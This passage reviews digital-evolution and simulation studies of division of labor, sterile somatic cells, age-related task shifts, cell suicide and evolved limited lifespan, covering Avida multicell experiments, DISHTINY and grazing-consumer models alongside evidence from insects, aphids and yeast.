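Goldsby ran 50 populations at each of three penalties, in which organisms lost 0, 25 or 50 processing cycles each time they switched tasks. She measured division of labor by mutual information, which is how much knowing an organism's identity reveals about the task it will perform. It is zero if all members do the same mix of tasks. The score rose from 0.49 with no penalty to 0.79 at 25 cycles and 1.09 at 50. Groups performed five or six kinds of task at every penalty, so the penalty changed how members divided the tasks without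 changing how many kinds the group performed.

The organisms coordinated differently depending on the work. In one version of the experiment, they could choose from 25 simple roles, and the best group that Goldsby examined filled 24 of them. Its evolved program multiplied the organism's row number in the five-by-five grid by 5, added the column number, and took the role with that number. Every cell produced a different number, from 0 to 24, and only role 0 earned nothing. With the logic tasks, groups relied on messages instead. When Goldsby disabled the messages, many groups could no longer reproduce within the time allowed.

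In the 2012 study, Goldsby and colleagues found that when switching tasks carried a heavy penalty, many individuals could no longer perform tasks without other group members. They describe this as individuals losing a function that the group gains, which also happens when single cells become parts of a body. Such an organism cannot benefit from leaving its group, so preserving itself by harming the group would also put its own ability to perform tasks at risk.

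### Specialization without a switching cost

Switching costs are enough to produce specialists in Avida, but they may not be necessary. In Goldsby's dissertation, the division-of-labor score without a switching cost was 0.07 when a group needed 250 units of resources to reproduce and 0.76 when it needed 1,000. The environment started with only 900 units, so groups that needed 1,000 had to wait for more to arrive, and those that collected every resource at the same time reproduced soonest. Specialists working in parallel could do this even if switching was free.

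Netz, Fawcett and colleagues (2025), in *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, produced specialization in a different way. They simulated groups of about 5, 10 or 33 individuals that improved at a task with practice and lost skill at tasks they neglected. Individuals lived for about 166 time steps and chose a task about every five steps, weighing their own skill against the group's needs.

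Even when individuals ignored their own skill and always chose the task the group most needed, they changed tasks fewer than 1.5 times in their lives on average, compared with about 17 times if they had chosen at random between two tasks. Newcomers took the tasks that had too few workers, which left the tasks roughly balanced, so few individuals had reason to switch until a death upset the balance. A death disturbs a small group more than a large one, so individuals in large groups switched less often.

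The model has no explicit switching cost, but a worker that switches is less skilled at its new task, which slows the group's work. But this slowdown cannot explain why individuals that ignored their own skill switched so little. Netz and colleagues therefore offer a real alternative to Goldsby's explanation, although they wrote the decision rules their individuals follow. They compared settings of those rules to find which made a group most successful, whereas Goldsby's organisms had to evolve their rules from an ancestor that did one task.

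Evidence from a third approach falls between the two. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* simulated workers that respond to a task when the need for it is strong enough. Specialists evolved when switching tasks took time. They also evolved in some cases where specialization had no direct benefit, because selection strongly favored an uneven spread of workers over tasks.

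Biologists have less evidence from animals. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* reports that ants lose time around a task switch, but notes that little empirical work supports the idea that such delays cause division of labor to evolve.

Specialists in the model by Netz and colleagues also give up less than Goldsby's. They can take up any task again and relearn it, while many of Goldsby's specialists had lost the ability to work alone.

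### Dangerous work late in life

Some roles are risky as well as specialized. A honeybee worker typically cleans cells first, then tends the brood, then stores food, and then forages. Biologists call this pattern temporal polyethism. Foraging can kill 1 to 10 percent of a colony per day, so one explanation is that colonies save the dangerous work for old workers, which have less time left to contribute. The main rival explanation is that workers start near the brood, where they are born, and drift outward as they look for work.

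Pierce (2012), in *The Evolution of Temporal Polyethism*, tested the first explanation in Avida. Each of 400 clonal colonies had to perform two logic tasks 250 times each to reproduce. One task was safe, and the other killed the organism in 25 percent of attempts, and those attempts did not count. Avida normally resets an organism to its state at birth when it divides, but here it did not, so organisms could grow old. Location had no effect on the work, which ruled out the rival explanation.

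The order of the tasks matters because an organism that tries the dangerous task first has a 25 percent chance of dying before it completes anything. If it does the safe task first, the colony always gets at least that task done. Death also harms the colony less if the organism has already reproduced, much as selection weakens with age.

Pierce started some populations with an ancestor that did the dangerous task first, and counted how many of 30 runs ended with organisms doing it later in life. The tasks, NOT and NAND, are named after logic operations.

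| Chance of death per attempt | NOT dangerous | NAND dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| 15% | 12 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| 20% | 22 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| 25% | 26 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

When neither task was dangerous, organisms performed the two at about the same average age. When the danger was low, most populations kept the order they had inherited. Pierce suggests that the pressure was weak because a colony needed both tasks done equally often, and doing the safe one first only produced a surplus of it. When both tasks carried some danger, 7 percent for one and 15 percent for the other, 22 and 23 of 30 populations reversed the order, far more than when a 15 percent task was paired with a safe one.

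Colonies can tolerate only so much danger. When both tasks killed 25 percent of the time, many colonies lost the ability to reproduce and survived only because the other colonies in their world could not reproduce either.

In one set of runs, Pierce also found that organisms did the safe task, then copied themselves, and did the dangerous task much later. Their behavior fits the definition of self-preservation early in life and becomes riskier once the colony has got most of what it needs from them. An organism that avoided the dangerous task altogether would live longer, but a colony of its clones would never reproduce.

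In the experiments, danger was enough to produce this pattern, but real insects may develop it in other ways. Pierce notes that when experimenters remove the oldest bees from a hive, the oldest that remain begin foraging early, and when they remove the youngest, some foragers return to caring for larvae. *A multi-scale review of the dynamics of collective behaviour* reports that experience with different tasks seems to drive the changes in cases where researchers can separate it from age. In simulations by Netz and colleagues, older individuals also settled into one task while younger ones switched more, although no task was dangerous.

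Evidence that age itself matters comes from *Tuberaphis styraci*, a social aphid that lives inside galls, which are swellings on plants. Its soldiers neither grow nor reproduce. Shibao, Kutsukake and Fukatsu (2021), in *Temporal division of labor in an aphid social system*, reared soldiers in groups of known age and found that young ones tended to clean the gall, while old ones preferred to attack intruders. Because soldiers are sterile, the colony loses only their remaining work when they die, and old soldiers have less of it left.

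## The evolution of sterile cells in digital multicellular organisms

Like aphid soldiers, most cells in an animal's body are sterile. A skin cell can divide, but none of its descendants will ever become a new animal. Biologists call such cells somatic cells, or soma. Germ cells are the cells that can found the next generation. Goldsby has asked why somatic cells evolve even though they are evolutionary dead ends.

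Relatedness partly explains why sterile cells evolve. An animal's cells all descend from one fertilized egg, so the genes in a skin cell are also in the germ cells, which pass them to the next generation. A cell's genes therefore lose little when the cell is sterile. Relatedness does not explain what the body gains from sterility, since a fertile cell could presumably do the same work.

### The dirty work hypothesis

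*The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes several possible benefits of sterile cells. One is that they can work while other cells reproduce, which helps when a cell cannot do both at once. In the green algae related to *Volvox*, for example, a cell needs the same internal structures to swim and to divide. Another is that setting germ cells aside early spares them many divisions, each of which can introduce copying errors.

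They tested the explanation that useful work damages the genome. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, and chloroplasts, which capture light in plants, both produce reactive oxygen species as by-products, and these can damage DNA. If some cells do the work and others don't, the others keep an undamaged copy of the genome for the next generation.

In *Mitochondrial DNA, chloroplast DNA and the origins of development in eukaryotic organisms*, Bendich (2010) developed a version of this idea for the small genomes of mitochondria and chloroplasts, which lie close to the source of the damage. Half of the mitochondrial DNA in a rat's heart is replaced in about a week, and half of the chloroplast DNA in the single-celled alga *Euglena* is gone after 1.6 cell doublings, while nuclear DNA is too stable for turnover to be detected. Bendich suggests that oxidative damage is the reason. A single-celled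 organism has to repair that damage because it has no other copy, but a multicellular organism can keep a clean copy in a few quiet cells and leave much of the damage in the others unrepaired.

This explanation for why soma evolved is hard to test. In *The PLOS Biology XV Collection* (Richardson, Schmid and colleagues, 2019), the biologist Harmit Malik points out that a researcher would have to observe the change as it happened. By then, experimenters had evolved simple clumps of cells from several single-celled species, but none with sterile cells.

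### Bodies of 25 cells

Goldsby and colleagues used software based on Avida to simulate populations of 400 multicellular organisms, which they call multicells. Each multicell began as one cell and could grow to 25 cells on a five-by-five grid, as its cells copied themselves and their offspring stayed in the body. The researchers ran 30 populations under each condition.

As in Goldsby's task-switching experiments, cells earned resources for their multicell by performing nine logic functions, each with its own limited resource. Each resource flowed into the multicell's surroundings at one unit per update, while 1 percent of the amount present flowed out. Once a multicell had collected 500 units, the software picked one of its cells at random, sometimes mutated it, and used it as the propagule, the single cell that founds a new multicell. The new multicell replaced another chosen at random.

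The ancestor performed only the NOT function, which was always harmless. Each time a cell performed any of the other eight functions, every instruction in its genome had a fixed chance of mutating. The researchers varied this damage rate between experiments. The damage could ruin a cell's ability to work or to copy itself, and a new body inherited whatever damage its founder had.

Performing the damaging functions could still greatly speed up a multicell's reproduction. In the long run, a multicell that relied on NOT could collect at most one unit per update, so it needed about 500 updates to reproduce. One that performed all nine functions could in principle reproduce in about 56. When the researchers made the resource for NOT unlimited, multicells never took up the damaging functions, and few of their cells became sterile.

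Mutation could also introduce an instruction that made a cell ineligible to be a propagule. Its descendants within the body were ineligible too, and no instruction reversed the change. These cells were sterile only in that they could not become propagules, since they could still divide inside the body. Goldsby and colleagues counted them as soma only if they also did a disproportionate share of the damaging work.

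### Sterility at intermediate damage rates

The table gives the results at each damage rate. The second column converts each rate into the average number of mutations that performing a damaging function once would cause in a genome of 100 instructions, the length that Vostinar and colleagues used.

| Damage rate per instruction | Mutations per performance | Sterile cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rare |
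| 0.0000075 | 0.00075 | Rare, and did less damaging work than fertile cells |
| 0.000075 | 0.0075 | Evolved, and did 88.67% of the damaging work |
| 0.00075 | 0.075 | 71.6% of cells, and did 99.01% of the damaging work |
| 0.0075 | 0.75 | Fewer than at 0.00075 |
| 0.075 | 7.5 | Rare |

At a mutation rate of 0.00075, the average sterile cell performed about 64 damaging functions and the average fertile cell performed 0.59. In a genome of 100 instructions, performing 64 damaging functions would cause nearly five mutations, so fewer than one sterile cell in 100 would still have an intact genome, while almost all fertile cells would.

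Sterile cells had no advantage without damage because a body picks only one founder cell at a time. When a cell becomes sterile, the other fertile cells' combined chance of being picked rises by exactly as much as its own chance falls. In Hamilton's rule, b therefore equals c, so a gene for sterility gains nothing even if all the cells are genetically identical, and it is selected against if they are not.

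A cell with a damaged genome loses less by becoming sterile, because it would have been a poor founder. Suppose damage makes a worker cell only 20 percent as good a founder as an undamaged cell. If it withdraws in favor of an undamaged cell, it gives up a chance to reproduce worth 0.2 and the other cell gains one worth 1, so sterility spreads if the relatedness between cells is above 0.2. Cells that grew from one founder are well above that, although the damage makes them less alike.

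At the highest rates, performing a damaging function once was enough to ruin a cell. Selection eliminated these functions, so multicells had no damaging work to delegate to sterile cells.

### Overworked cells came first

Sterile cells that do damaging work could have evolved in two ways. Either cells took up the work first and the workers later became sterile, or some cells became sterile first and later took up the work. Sterility has no benefit until there is damage to avoid, so the second way would have depended on luck. Sterility may even have been harmful at first. At the lowest damage rate, the rare sterile cells did less work than the others, and Goldsby and colleagues think a newly mutated sterility instruction tends to disrupt whatever the program was already doing.

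Goldsby and colleagues traced the ancestors of an evolved multicell in each of the 30 populations at 0.00075 and recorded what every cell in every ancestral body did. The damaging work came before sterility, with an intermediate step they had not expected. In that step, the bodies divided the work unequally. Some cells, which they call pseudo-soma, did most of it while remaining eligible to be the founder. These overworked cells later became sterile, and the average workload of the fertile cells fell in all 30 populations when this happened.

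A rough calculation shows why the intermediate step was useful. Suppose that a body needs 1,150 damaging performances to reproduce, about 64 for each of 18 cells, and that its genomes have 100 instructions. If all 25 cells share the work equally, a randomly chosen founder has about a 3 percent chance of carrying no new mutations. If 18 cells do all the work but can still become founders, the chance is 29 percent, because the other 7 cells have no new mutations. If the 18 workers are sterile, the chance is 100 percent. Each step improves on the one before it, though the real differences in fitness were smaller because most bodies can tolerate a few mutations.

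As in the tournament experiments, cells that shared a program needed some way to take on different roles. The researchers disabled instructions in evolved multicells and found that cells relied on messages from their neighbors in 29 of the 30 populations and on their location in the body in 12. A program can use location with a few instructions. One stores a cell's column and row numbers, the next compares them, and a third makes the cell sterile if the column number is smaller. This would sterilize the ten cells on one side of the grid's diagonal, along with any offspring they placed on the other side.

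Goldsby and colleagues also ran a control in which cells could not be overworked. Whenever a fertile cell performed a damaging function, the software applied the damage to whichever fertile cell had the least so far. Only 6.4 percent of cells became sterile, compared with 71.6 percent in the original experiment, and these did much less of the work.

The control is good evidence for the route because it still allowed the same outcome. The rule spread damage only among fertile cells, so a body that already had sterile workers could keep its germ cells clean, but populations rarely reached that state without the intermediate step. The rule also made damaging work more harmful to a body with no sterile cells, because it damaged every possible founder, and this may have discouraged such work.

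### Cells that escape sterility

In a body with sterile workers, a cell that loses the sterility instruction before executing it can do damaging work and still be chosen as the founder. Goldsby and colleagues call such cells defectors. To see how defectors would fare, they took populations that had evolved soma at a damage rate of 0.00075, deleted the instruction from randomly chosen cells' genomes, and marked those cells as eligible to be founders. They then ran the populations for another 2,000 updates.

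Defectors became more common at first and then went extinct. They spread early on because a worker that becomes fertile gains a chance of founding the next body. In a body with 18 sterile workers and 7 germ cells, it is one of 8 candidates, so that chance goes from zero to 1 in 8.

But that advantage lasts only one generation. A body that grows from a defector contains only defectors, which compete only with one another. None of them is sterile, so if they still divide the work the same way, the next founder has a 72 percent chance of being an overworked cell. The chance that a quiet cell is the founder three generations in a row is about 2 percent. Damage therefore builds up in defector lineages, while bodies with sterile workers pass on a clean genome each time.

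Goldsby and colleagues point to two features that made defection easier to overcome. Each body grew from a single cell and went through few divisions, so its cells had little chance to become different from one another. In terms of the Price equation, selection had little variation to act on within bodies and a lot between them.

The same reasoning weakens a popular explanation for why animals set aside germ cells, which is that this stops selfish cells from competing to reproduce. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, note that a selfish mutation has to arise anew within one animal's lifetime, because if the animal's offspring inherit it, all their cells are selfish, leaving no cooperators to exploit. They conclude that such competition could have produced the germline only under very restricted conditions,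 if at all.

*Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable* compares engineered strains of budding yeast that differ only in whether the cells stay together and whether some of them irreversibly become somatic cells. It reports that when somatic cells share what they produce, staying together can keep non-differentiating mutants from taking over, because it gives germ cells preferential access to the benefits their own somatic cells provide.

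A cell could also escape by reverting to single-celled life. Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) studied digital multicells that did this in *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*. A single cell cannot hand its damaging work to another cell, so the reverted organisms tended to have lower fitness than ancestors that had divided the labor. New multicellular groups often revert to single cells, and dividing the labor made these reversions less likely to succeed.

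### Work that only sterile cells could do

Sterile cells also allowed multicells to perform functions that were otherwise too harmful. Goldsby and colleagues made the functions progressively more damaging, up to a rate of 0.006 for the most damaging one. In a second set of runs, they kept the same rates but did not allow cells to become sterile.

When sterility was possible, 27 of 30 populations evolved soma, and 24 of those 27 evolved to perform the most damaging function. Without sterility, only 3 of 30 populations evolved to perform it, and they did so an average of 236 times, compared with about 1,110 when sterility was possible. The two counts are not quite equivalent because the first leaves out the three populations that never evolved soma, but even if none of those three performed the function, it evolved in eight times as many populations with sterility as without.

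The most damaging function's rate of 0.006 was close to 0.0075, a rate at which sterile cells had been less common in the first experiment. But all eight damaging functions in that experiment were equally harmful, so a multicell had no milder ones to start with. With graded damage, a multicell could evolve sterile workers while performing the milder functions and then give them the harsher ones.

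Badly damaged cells could keep working for a while because they needed only part of their genome. In the two evolved genomes that Goldsby and colleagues describe in detail, sterile cells repeatedly ran the same short stretch of instructions to perform functions. Mutations elsewhere, such as in the code for copying, would not have stopped the cells from performing those functions.

### The evolution of aging

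The ancestral multicells did not age. Their cells performed only the harmless function, so a multicell collected resources as fast after 10,000 updates as it had when young, although a new multicell could still displace it at any time.

This changed once multicells evolved to perform damaging functions. Their cells' programs deteriorated as they worked, and the multicells slowed down. Goldsby and colleagues found that, between updates 9,000 and 10,000, the median multicell that had evolved sterile cells collected resources at 0.182 of its rate in the first 1,000 updates. Where sterility was not possible, the figure was 0.395. Multicells therefore aged even without sterile cells, but aged faster with them. Because these figures are relative to each multicell's own early rate, they do not show which kind collected more in old age.

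The damaging functions let a young body reproduce sooner, and their cost came later, a trade-off that biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy.

The decline came so late that selection can hardly have acted on it, as Hamilton's analysis of aging would predict. The number of multicells was fixed, so each new one replaced another, and multicells lived, on average, about as long as they took to reproduce. If that was 500 updates, roughly what the ancestor needed, only about 1 multicell in 66 million would have survived for 9,000 updates. Evolved multicells reproduced faster, so they would have been replaced even sooner.

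The aging in this experiment was a side effect of useful work, and a multicell that could have done the same work without slowing down would have been at least as fit. In the suicide experiments, by contrast, selection favored death itself because it helped relatives.

Some living organisms fit the same pattern. According to *Asymmetry, division of labour and the evolution of ageing in multicellular organisms*, many species that age very slowly or not at all, such as the freshwater polyp *Hydra* and various plants, have stem cells that can become any type of cell in the body. This ability seems at odds with a strict division between germ and soma. Long-lived plants can also shed damaged parts, such as old leaves.

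### Evidence from living organisms

Some evidence from living cells supports the idea that work damages DNA. *Oxidative and Glycation Damage to Mitochondrial DNA and Plastid DNA*, a review of research on plants, reports more damage per unit of DNA in mitochondria and chloroplasts than in the nucleus. The damage increases as cells from a plant's growing tip develop into green leaf, and repair appears to decrease. Bendich's hypothesis fits these findings, since a plant's germ cells come from quiet cells in the growing tip. It also predicts that mitochondrial and chloroplast DNA should vary little among germ cells and more among somatic cells, which researchers could test by sequencing single cells.

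Radzvilavicius and colleagues are skeptical that protecting cells from metabolic work explains the germline. One of their objections is that testes have a high metabolic rate and produce sperm continuously. A man's sperm have been through about 400 cell divisions by the time he is 30, and they pass many new mutations to his children. Most mutations in animals' mitochondrial DNA also seem to come from copying errors, not from reactive oxygen species.

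Their own model weighs two effects of the cell divisions that lead to an egg or sperm. Each division adds copying errors, which favors setting germ cells aside early. But each division also distributes the mitochondria at random, so some cells end up with fewer faulty ones, and selection can then favor the offspring of the best cells. In the model, it is better to make germ cells late, from the same stem cells as the rest of the adult body, when copying errors are rare, and to set them aside early when errors are common. Plants, flatworms and several other groups make their germ cells late, even though they have specialized tissues.

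The model does not rule out dirty work. It assumes that damage from reactive oxygen species builds up at the same rate in every cell, whether or not the cell is set aside, so quiet cells cannot be less damaged than busy ones. The model also addresses when in an animal's development its germ cells should separate from the rest, which is a narrower question than the one Goldsby and colleagues asked, why some cells should give up reproduction at all. The objection about testes applies to both questions, since it concerns a germline that works hard and still reproduces.

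Goldsby and colleagues suggest that dirty work could also matter in insect colonies. Queens and workers of the same species can differ a hundredfold in lifespan, and a queen that does not forage avoids the damage that flight may cause. Chase (2014), in *A Fool to Do Your Dirty Work?*, adds that the idea could apply to the division of labor between RNA, which early life may have used for both information and chemical work, and DNA, which now stores the information. The digital experiments tested neither case.

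### What the experimenters built in

Several features of the experiment made sterile cells possible or gave them an advantage. The most important is that the software reproduced the groups. *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021) reports that each organism in Goldsby's experiments lived in a separate space of fixed size and competed for a limited number of such spaces. The design included one kind of reproduction that enlarged a body and another that founded a new one. A cell could not leave its body, invade another, or control when it started a new one. The experiment can therefore show what may evolve once cells live and reproduce as a group, but not how they come to do so.

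Goldsby and colleagues also built single-cell founding into the experiment, which kept relatedness high and ensured that defectors soon shared bodies only with other defectors. If several cells had founded each body, defectors could have shared bodies with intact cells for many generations and relied on them for clean founders. The experiment did not vary the number of founders, so it does not show how many per body would have let defectors win.

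The software also chose the founder at random from the eligible cells, so a body could not evolve to pick its least damaged cell. Goldsby and colleagues describe no way for cells to repair their genomes. Sterility was the only way to keep a worker from becoming a founder, and it might have been less valuable if bodies could have chosen their founders or cells could have repaired their genomes. Bendich points out that single-celled organisms manage by repair alone.

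Finally, a single mutation could supply the whole sterility mechanism, including the rule that a sterile cell's descendants are sterile. Whether such a rule should evolve is a separate question, because working cells could instead produce some offspring that return to reproducing. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* (Gao, Park et al., 2021) modeled simple organisms in which either could happen. Permanently somatic lineages evolved only if changing type carried a penalty for cells, working cells helped the organism a great deal, and the organism was large enough. Goldsby's multicells had at most 25 cells, but their sterility was permanent regardless of size because the instruction made it so.

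Goldsby and colleagues claim only that the trade-off between doing work and keeping the genome undamaged is sufficient for sterile cells to evolve. They accept that other pressures could have the same effect or act alongside it. Their results support the claim for organisms that already reproduce as multicellular bodies. Other researchers have since left it to the cells to form groups and start new ones.

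## Self-destruction and limited lifespan without a built-in group life cycle

In Goldsby's experiments, the software founded a new body whenever an existing one had collected enough resources. Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria removed this rule in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*. In their system, DISHTINY, all cells live on one grid of 3,600 tiles, and the software neither copies groups nor reserves space for them. Groups grow, spread and disappear only through what their cells do, so the system can be used to test whether cells still sacrifice themselves.

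### Cells that form their own groups

A DISHTINY cell collects a resource and can use one unit of it to place a daughter on a neighboring tile, which kills any cell already there. Each cell has a group number. A daughter either inherits its parent's number and joins its group, or gets a new random number and founds a new one. Each group therefore descends from a single cell, and its members are nearly clones. Cells can check without error whether a neighbor belongs to their group.

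Moreno and Ofria gave groups a reason to cooperate. From time to time, resource appears at a point and spreads outward in a wave. The cell at that point becomes active and signals to neighbors in its own group, which do the same, so the group can harvest the wave as it spreads. Each cell then rests. If the group is too small, its members miss most of the wave. If it is too large, the signal travels beyond the wave's limit, and the cells there collect nothing and miss later waves while they rest. Medium-sized, round groups collect the most per cell.

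One instruction killed the cell that executed it. The researchers left it out of the programs that started each run, but mutation could introduce it. When a cell died, any neighbors it had marked as heirs received its stored resource plus half the amount needed to make a new cell.

In half of the runs, groups had no such function, and every cell received resource at the same steady rate regardless of its group's size or shape. Moreno and Ofria combined each kind of supply with either a single level of groups or small groups nested inside large ones, and ran 40 populations under each of the four conditions.

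### How groups lived and reproduced

Under all four conditions, cells in the interior of a group reproduced less than cells at its edge. A birth in the interior kills a fellow member, whereas a birth at the edge can take a tile from another group. Cells also gave more resource to group members than to unrelated neighbors, even when the recipient was neither their parent nor their daughter.

Groups evolved several ways to reproduce. Some treated their offspring groups like any other neighbor, and some budded repeatedly and kept cooperating with the buds. In other populations, new groups formed at the edges of the parent group and quickly replaced most or all of it, or formed in the middle and replaced it from the inside out. The parent group does not survive either kind of replacement, much as a salmon dies after spawning.

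To check whether the inside-out pattern was useful, Moreno and Ofria disabled the instruction that started the new groups. The original strain won all 20 contests against the altered one. In a similar test, a strain that arranged its small groups in long strings won only 6 of 20 contests against a version that did not.

### Testing whether the deaths were useful

Moreno and Ofria found two strains in which cell suicide was several orders of magnitude more common than elsewhere in their runs. It caused 2 percent of cell deaths in strain A and 15 percent in strain B. Suicide can therefore evolve without software that reproduces groups, but it remained very rare in nearly all of the 160 populations.

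They then replaced the suicide instructions in each strain with instructions that do nothing. In each contest, ten cells of the original and ten of the altered strain started on an empty grid. Strain A won 18 of 20 contests against its altered version, and strain B won all 20.

The researchers also tested whether it mattered which cells died and when. They killed the altered strains' cells at random, at the rate at which the original strain's cells killed themselves. The originals still won at least 18 of 20 contests. Alone, this result is weak evidence that the deaths were useful, because deaths that were merely less harmful than random ones would produce it too. Together with the first set of contests, it suggests that the original strains had evolved to die in useful places or at useful times.

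Moreno and Ofria did not identify what the deaths accomplished. The resource passed to heirs is probably not the whole explanation, since it amounts to only half of what it takes to produce a cell, plus whatever the dead cell had saved. Deaths in the interior may also help by freeing tiles, so that the next birth there does not have to kill a working cell.

### What the system still supplied

Strain A evolved in a population where groups had no role in collecting resource. Moreno and Ofria suggest that reliable kin recognition might be enough for some cooperation to evolve if organisms compete for limited space and mix little. But cells could recognize their groups under every condition, so the experiment does not show how much recognition contributes beyond the effect of living near relatives. Strain B is less informative because the paper reports its experimental condition inconsistently.

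The experiment limits how long groups can live but does not make them reproduce. Each cell has a counter that starts at zero in the founder of a group. A daughter that stays in the group starts one step above its parent, and every counter rises by one every 512 updates. In the large groups, a cell whose counter reaches 9 can no longer add cells to its group, and after two more steps it can no longer harvest waves. Large groups therefore cannot keep growing for more than about 4,600 updates, although their cells can still found new groups.

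Moreno and Ofria introduced this rule because established groups would otherwise have had a large advantage over new ones. They acknowledge that it is heavy-handed and enforces a cycle of birth and death instead of letting one evolve. The rule may also have made suicide more useful, since an old cell that can no longer enlarge its group occupies a tile that a younger cell could use.

Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) later used the same system to follow one evolving population in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*. They described ten distinct body forms, several of which grew asymmetrically and had separate life stages. New forms did not always bring greater complexity or better adaptation.

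*Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (2024) describes VitaNova, a system in which agents organize themselves into reproducing groups without any direct reward for cooperating or staying together. The paper contrasts VitaNova with a 2019 version of DISHTINY, where coordination served to maximize the harvest. The contrast is weaker for later DISHTINY runs in which groups had no role in the harvest.

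### A model in which lifespan evolves

A simpler model has no groups. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, simulated consumers that live on a resource they can use up, as grazing animals live on grass. Each site on a grid is empty, holds only the resource, or holds a consumer and the resource it lives on. The sites change according to four rules.

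| Site now | Site next | Probability per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Resource | g for each neighboring site with resource and no consumer |
| Resource | Consumer | p for each neighboring consumer |
| Consumer | Empty, because the consumer has used up the resource and starved | v |
| Consumer | Resource, because the consumer has died early and left the resource behind | q |

Each site has four neighbors, which spread resource independently. For example, if g is 0.05 and an empty site has two neighbors with resource, its chance of gaining resource is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. An occupied site cannot spread resource to its neighbors.

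Each consumer has a probability q of dying even when it still has food. Offspring inherit q and the reproduction rate p from their parent, each sometimes with a small mutation up or down. A consumer with a q of zero can die only of starvation. Werfel and colleagues call such consumers immortal.

With g and v both at 0.05, q evolved to 0.185 and p to its maximum of 1. A consumer's food would have lasted 20 steps on average, but the evolved consumers lived for only about 4, and nearly four out of five deaths happened while food remained. In this basic model, q evolved above zero at every combination of g and v that Werfel and colleagues tried.

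In Goldsby's multicells, aging was a side effect of damaging work. Here the consumers do not wear out and gain no fertility from a higher q, so the trait that evolves is death itself.

### Immortal invaders

The researchers also placed single mutants in established populations and followed each lineage until either it or the residents died out. The paper's 2015 preprint reports that, with g and v at 0.05, a consumer whose descendants could evolve a limited lifespan took over an immortal population in 2.5 percent of attempts, compared with 0.002 percent for a consumer of the residents' own immortal type.

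In the opposite direction, immortal mutants failed in all 4.5 million attempts to take over populations with limited lifespans. Most single mutants die out by chance even if they are as fit as the residents. But if the immortals had succeeded as often as the preprint reports for consumers of the residents' own type under each condition, they would have taken over about 270 times. Their complete failure is therefore strong evidence that they were at a disadvantage.

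That disadvantage takes time to appear. When Werfel and colleagues introduced a longer-lived mutant, it had more descendants than the residents did for dozens or even hundreds of generations. Its lineage eventually lost because long-lived consumers use up the resource around them, leaving their descendants in depleted surroundings. A consumer that dies early leaves resource that can spread into nearby empty sites, and the closest consumers are likely to be its relatives.

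Immortal populations also persisted in fewer combinations of g and v than populations that could evolve a limited lifespan, 17 of 25 compared with all 25, even when tested on grids of up to four million sites.

Consumers that could not evolve to die early evolved to reproduce less. With g and v at 0.1, immortals evolved a p of only 0.24. When q could evolve too, p rose to almost 1 and q to 0.215, so early death replaced slow reproduction. A mutant with a p of 1 and a q of 0.2 did better than the slow-breeding immortals from the start. Its short life was a sacrifice only compared with consumers that reproduce just as fast and live longer.

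### Why the effect disappears with mixing

In a well-mixed version of the model, every consumer has access to the average amount of resource in the whole population. Its expected births per step are p multiplied by the fraction of sites that hold free resource, which is R, and its chance of dying is v + q. The population is steady when the two are equal, so

R = (v + q) / p

As in the earlier arithmetic, the type that can maintain itself with the fewest openings wins when space is crowded, so a mutant spreads if its (v + q) / p is lower than the residents'. With v at 0.05, p at 1 and q at 0.185, R, the fraction of sites with free resource, is 0.235. An immortal mutant in this population gains 0.235 offspring per step and dies at a rate of only 0.05, so its numbers grow by about 18 percent per step. It takes over and reduces the free resource to 5 percent of sites. Consumers that die early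 still leave food behind, but their relatives get no more of it than anyone else.

Werfel and colleagues changed many other rules to see when a limited lifespan still evolved. The table gives some of their results, with g and v at 0.05 unless noted.

| Rule changed | Evolved q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.185 |
| Newborns can replace adult consumers | 0.40 |
| Consumers swap places with neighboring consumers | 0.053 |
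| Consumers move onto nearby free resource | 0.032 |
| Resource spreads up to 5 sites away | 0 |
| Resource also spreads from occupied sites, at a third of the normal rate | 0.010 |
| Resource also spreads from occupied sites, at half the normal rate | 0 |
| Consumers mate within a 7-by-7 block (g = 0.1, v = 0.2) | 0.087 |
| Consumers mate with anyone in the population (g = 0.1, v = 0.2) | 0 |

Limited lifespan therefore depends on scarce food and on relatives staying close together. It can also require a lot of space. When offspring could land up to three sites away, populations always died out on a grid of 250 by 250 sites, survived in 3 of 10 runs on a 500 by 500 grid, and always survived on a 750 by 750 grid. On the smaller grids, offspring spread too widely for local differences in food to last. Selection then favored longer lives and faster breeding until the consumers had eaten everything.

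### Restraint in response to crowding

Consumers can also avoid depleting their surroundings without dying. Werfel and Bar-Yam (2004), in *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication*, modeled predators or parasites that send out a signal when neighbors surround them. Individuals that received the signal could evolve any response to it. They consistently evolved to reproduce less when they received it and more when they did not.

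Individuals that send the signal lose nothing by holding back because they have no room for offspring anyway, but those that receive it may still have space to reproduce and so may give up offspring. Restraint triggered by a signal outcompeted restraint that did not depend on one, probably because individuals gave up offspring only where crowding was a problem. This resembles the organisms that sensed how many relatives surrounded them before exploding, except that here individuals give up offspring rather than their lives.

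Individuals that ignored the signal could not take over, because their offspring also ignored it, clustered around them and ran out of food. The immortal consumers fail for the same reason.

### The objection from researchers on aging

Biologists have disputed for much longer whether evolution has programmed animals to age. Thomas Kirkwood argued in 2005 that cheaters would undermine such a program, because a mutation that switched it off would spread. Like most researchers on aging, he attributes bodily decline to selection weakening with age.

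Kowald and Kirkwood (2016), in *Can aging be programmed?*, examined the main models that support programmed aging and reran several of them. In a model by Travis, death at a set age evolved only if older individuals were already less fertile, so the model could not explain how aging began. In a model by Martins, short-lived individuals outcompeted long-lived ones because their faster turnover spread useful mutations sooner. When Kowald and Kirkwood stopped the environment from changing, the long-lived type won more than 95 percent of the contests.

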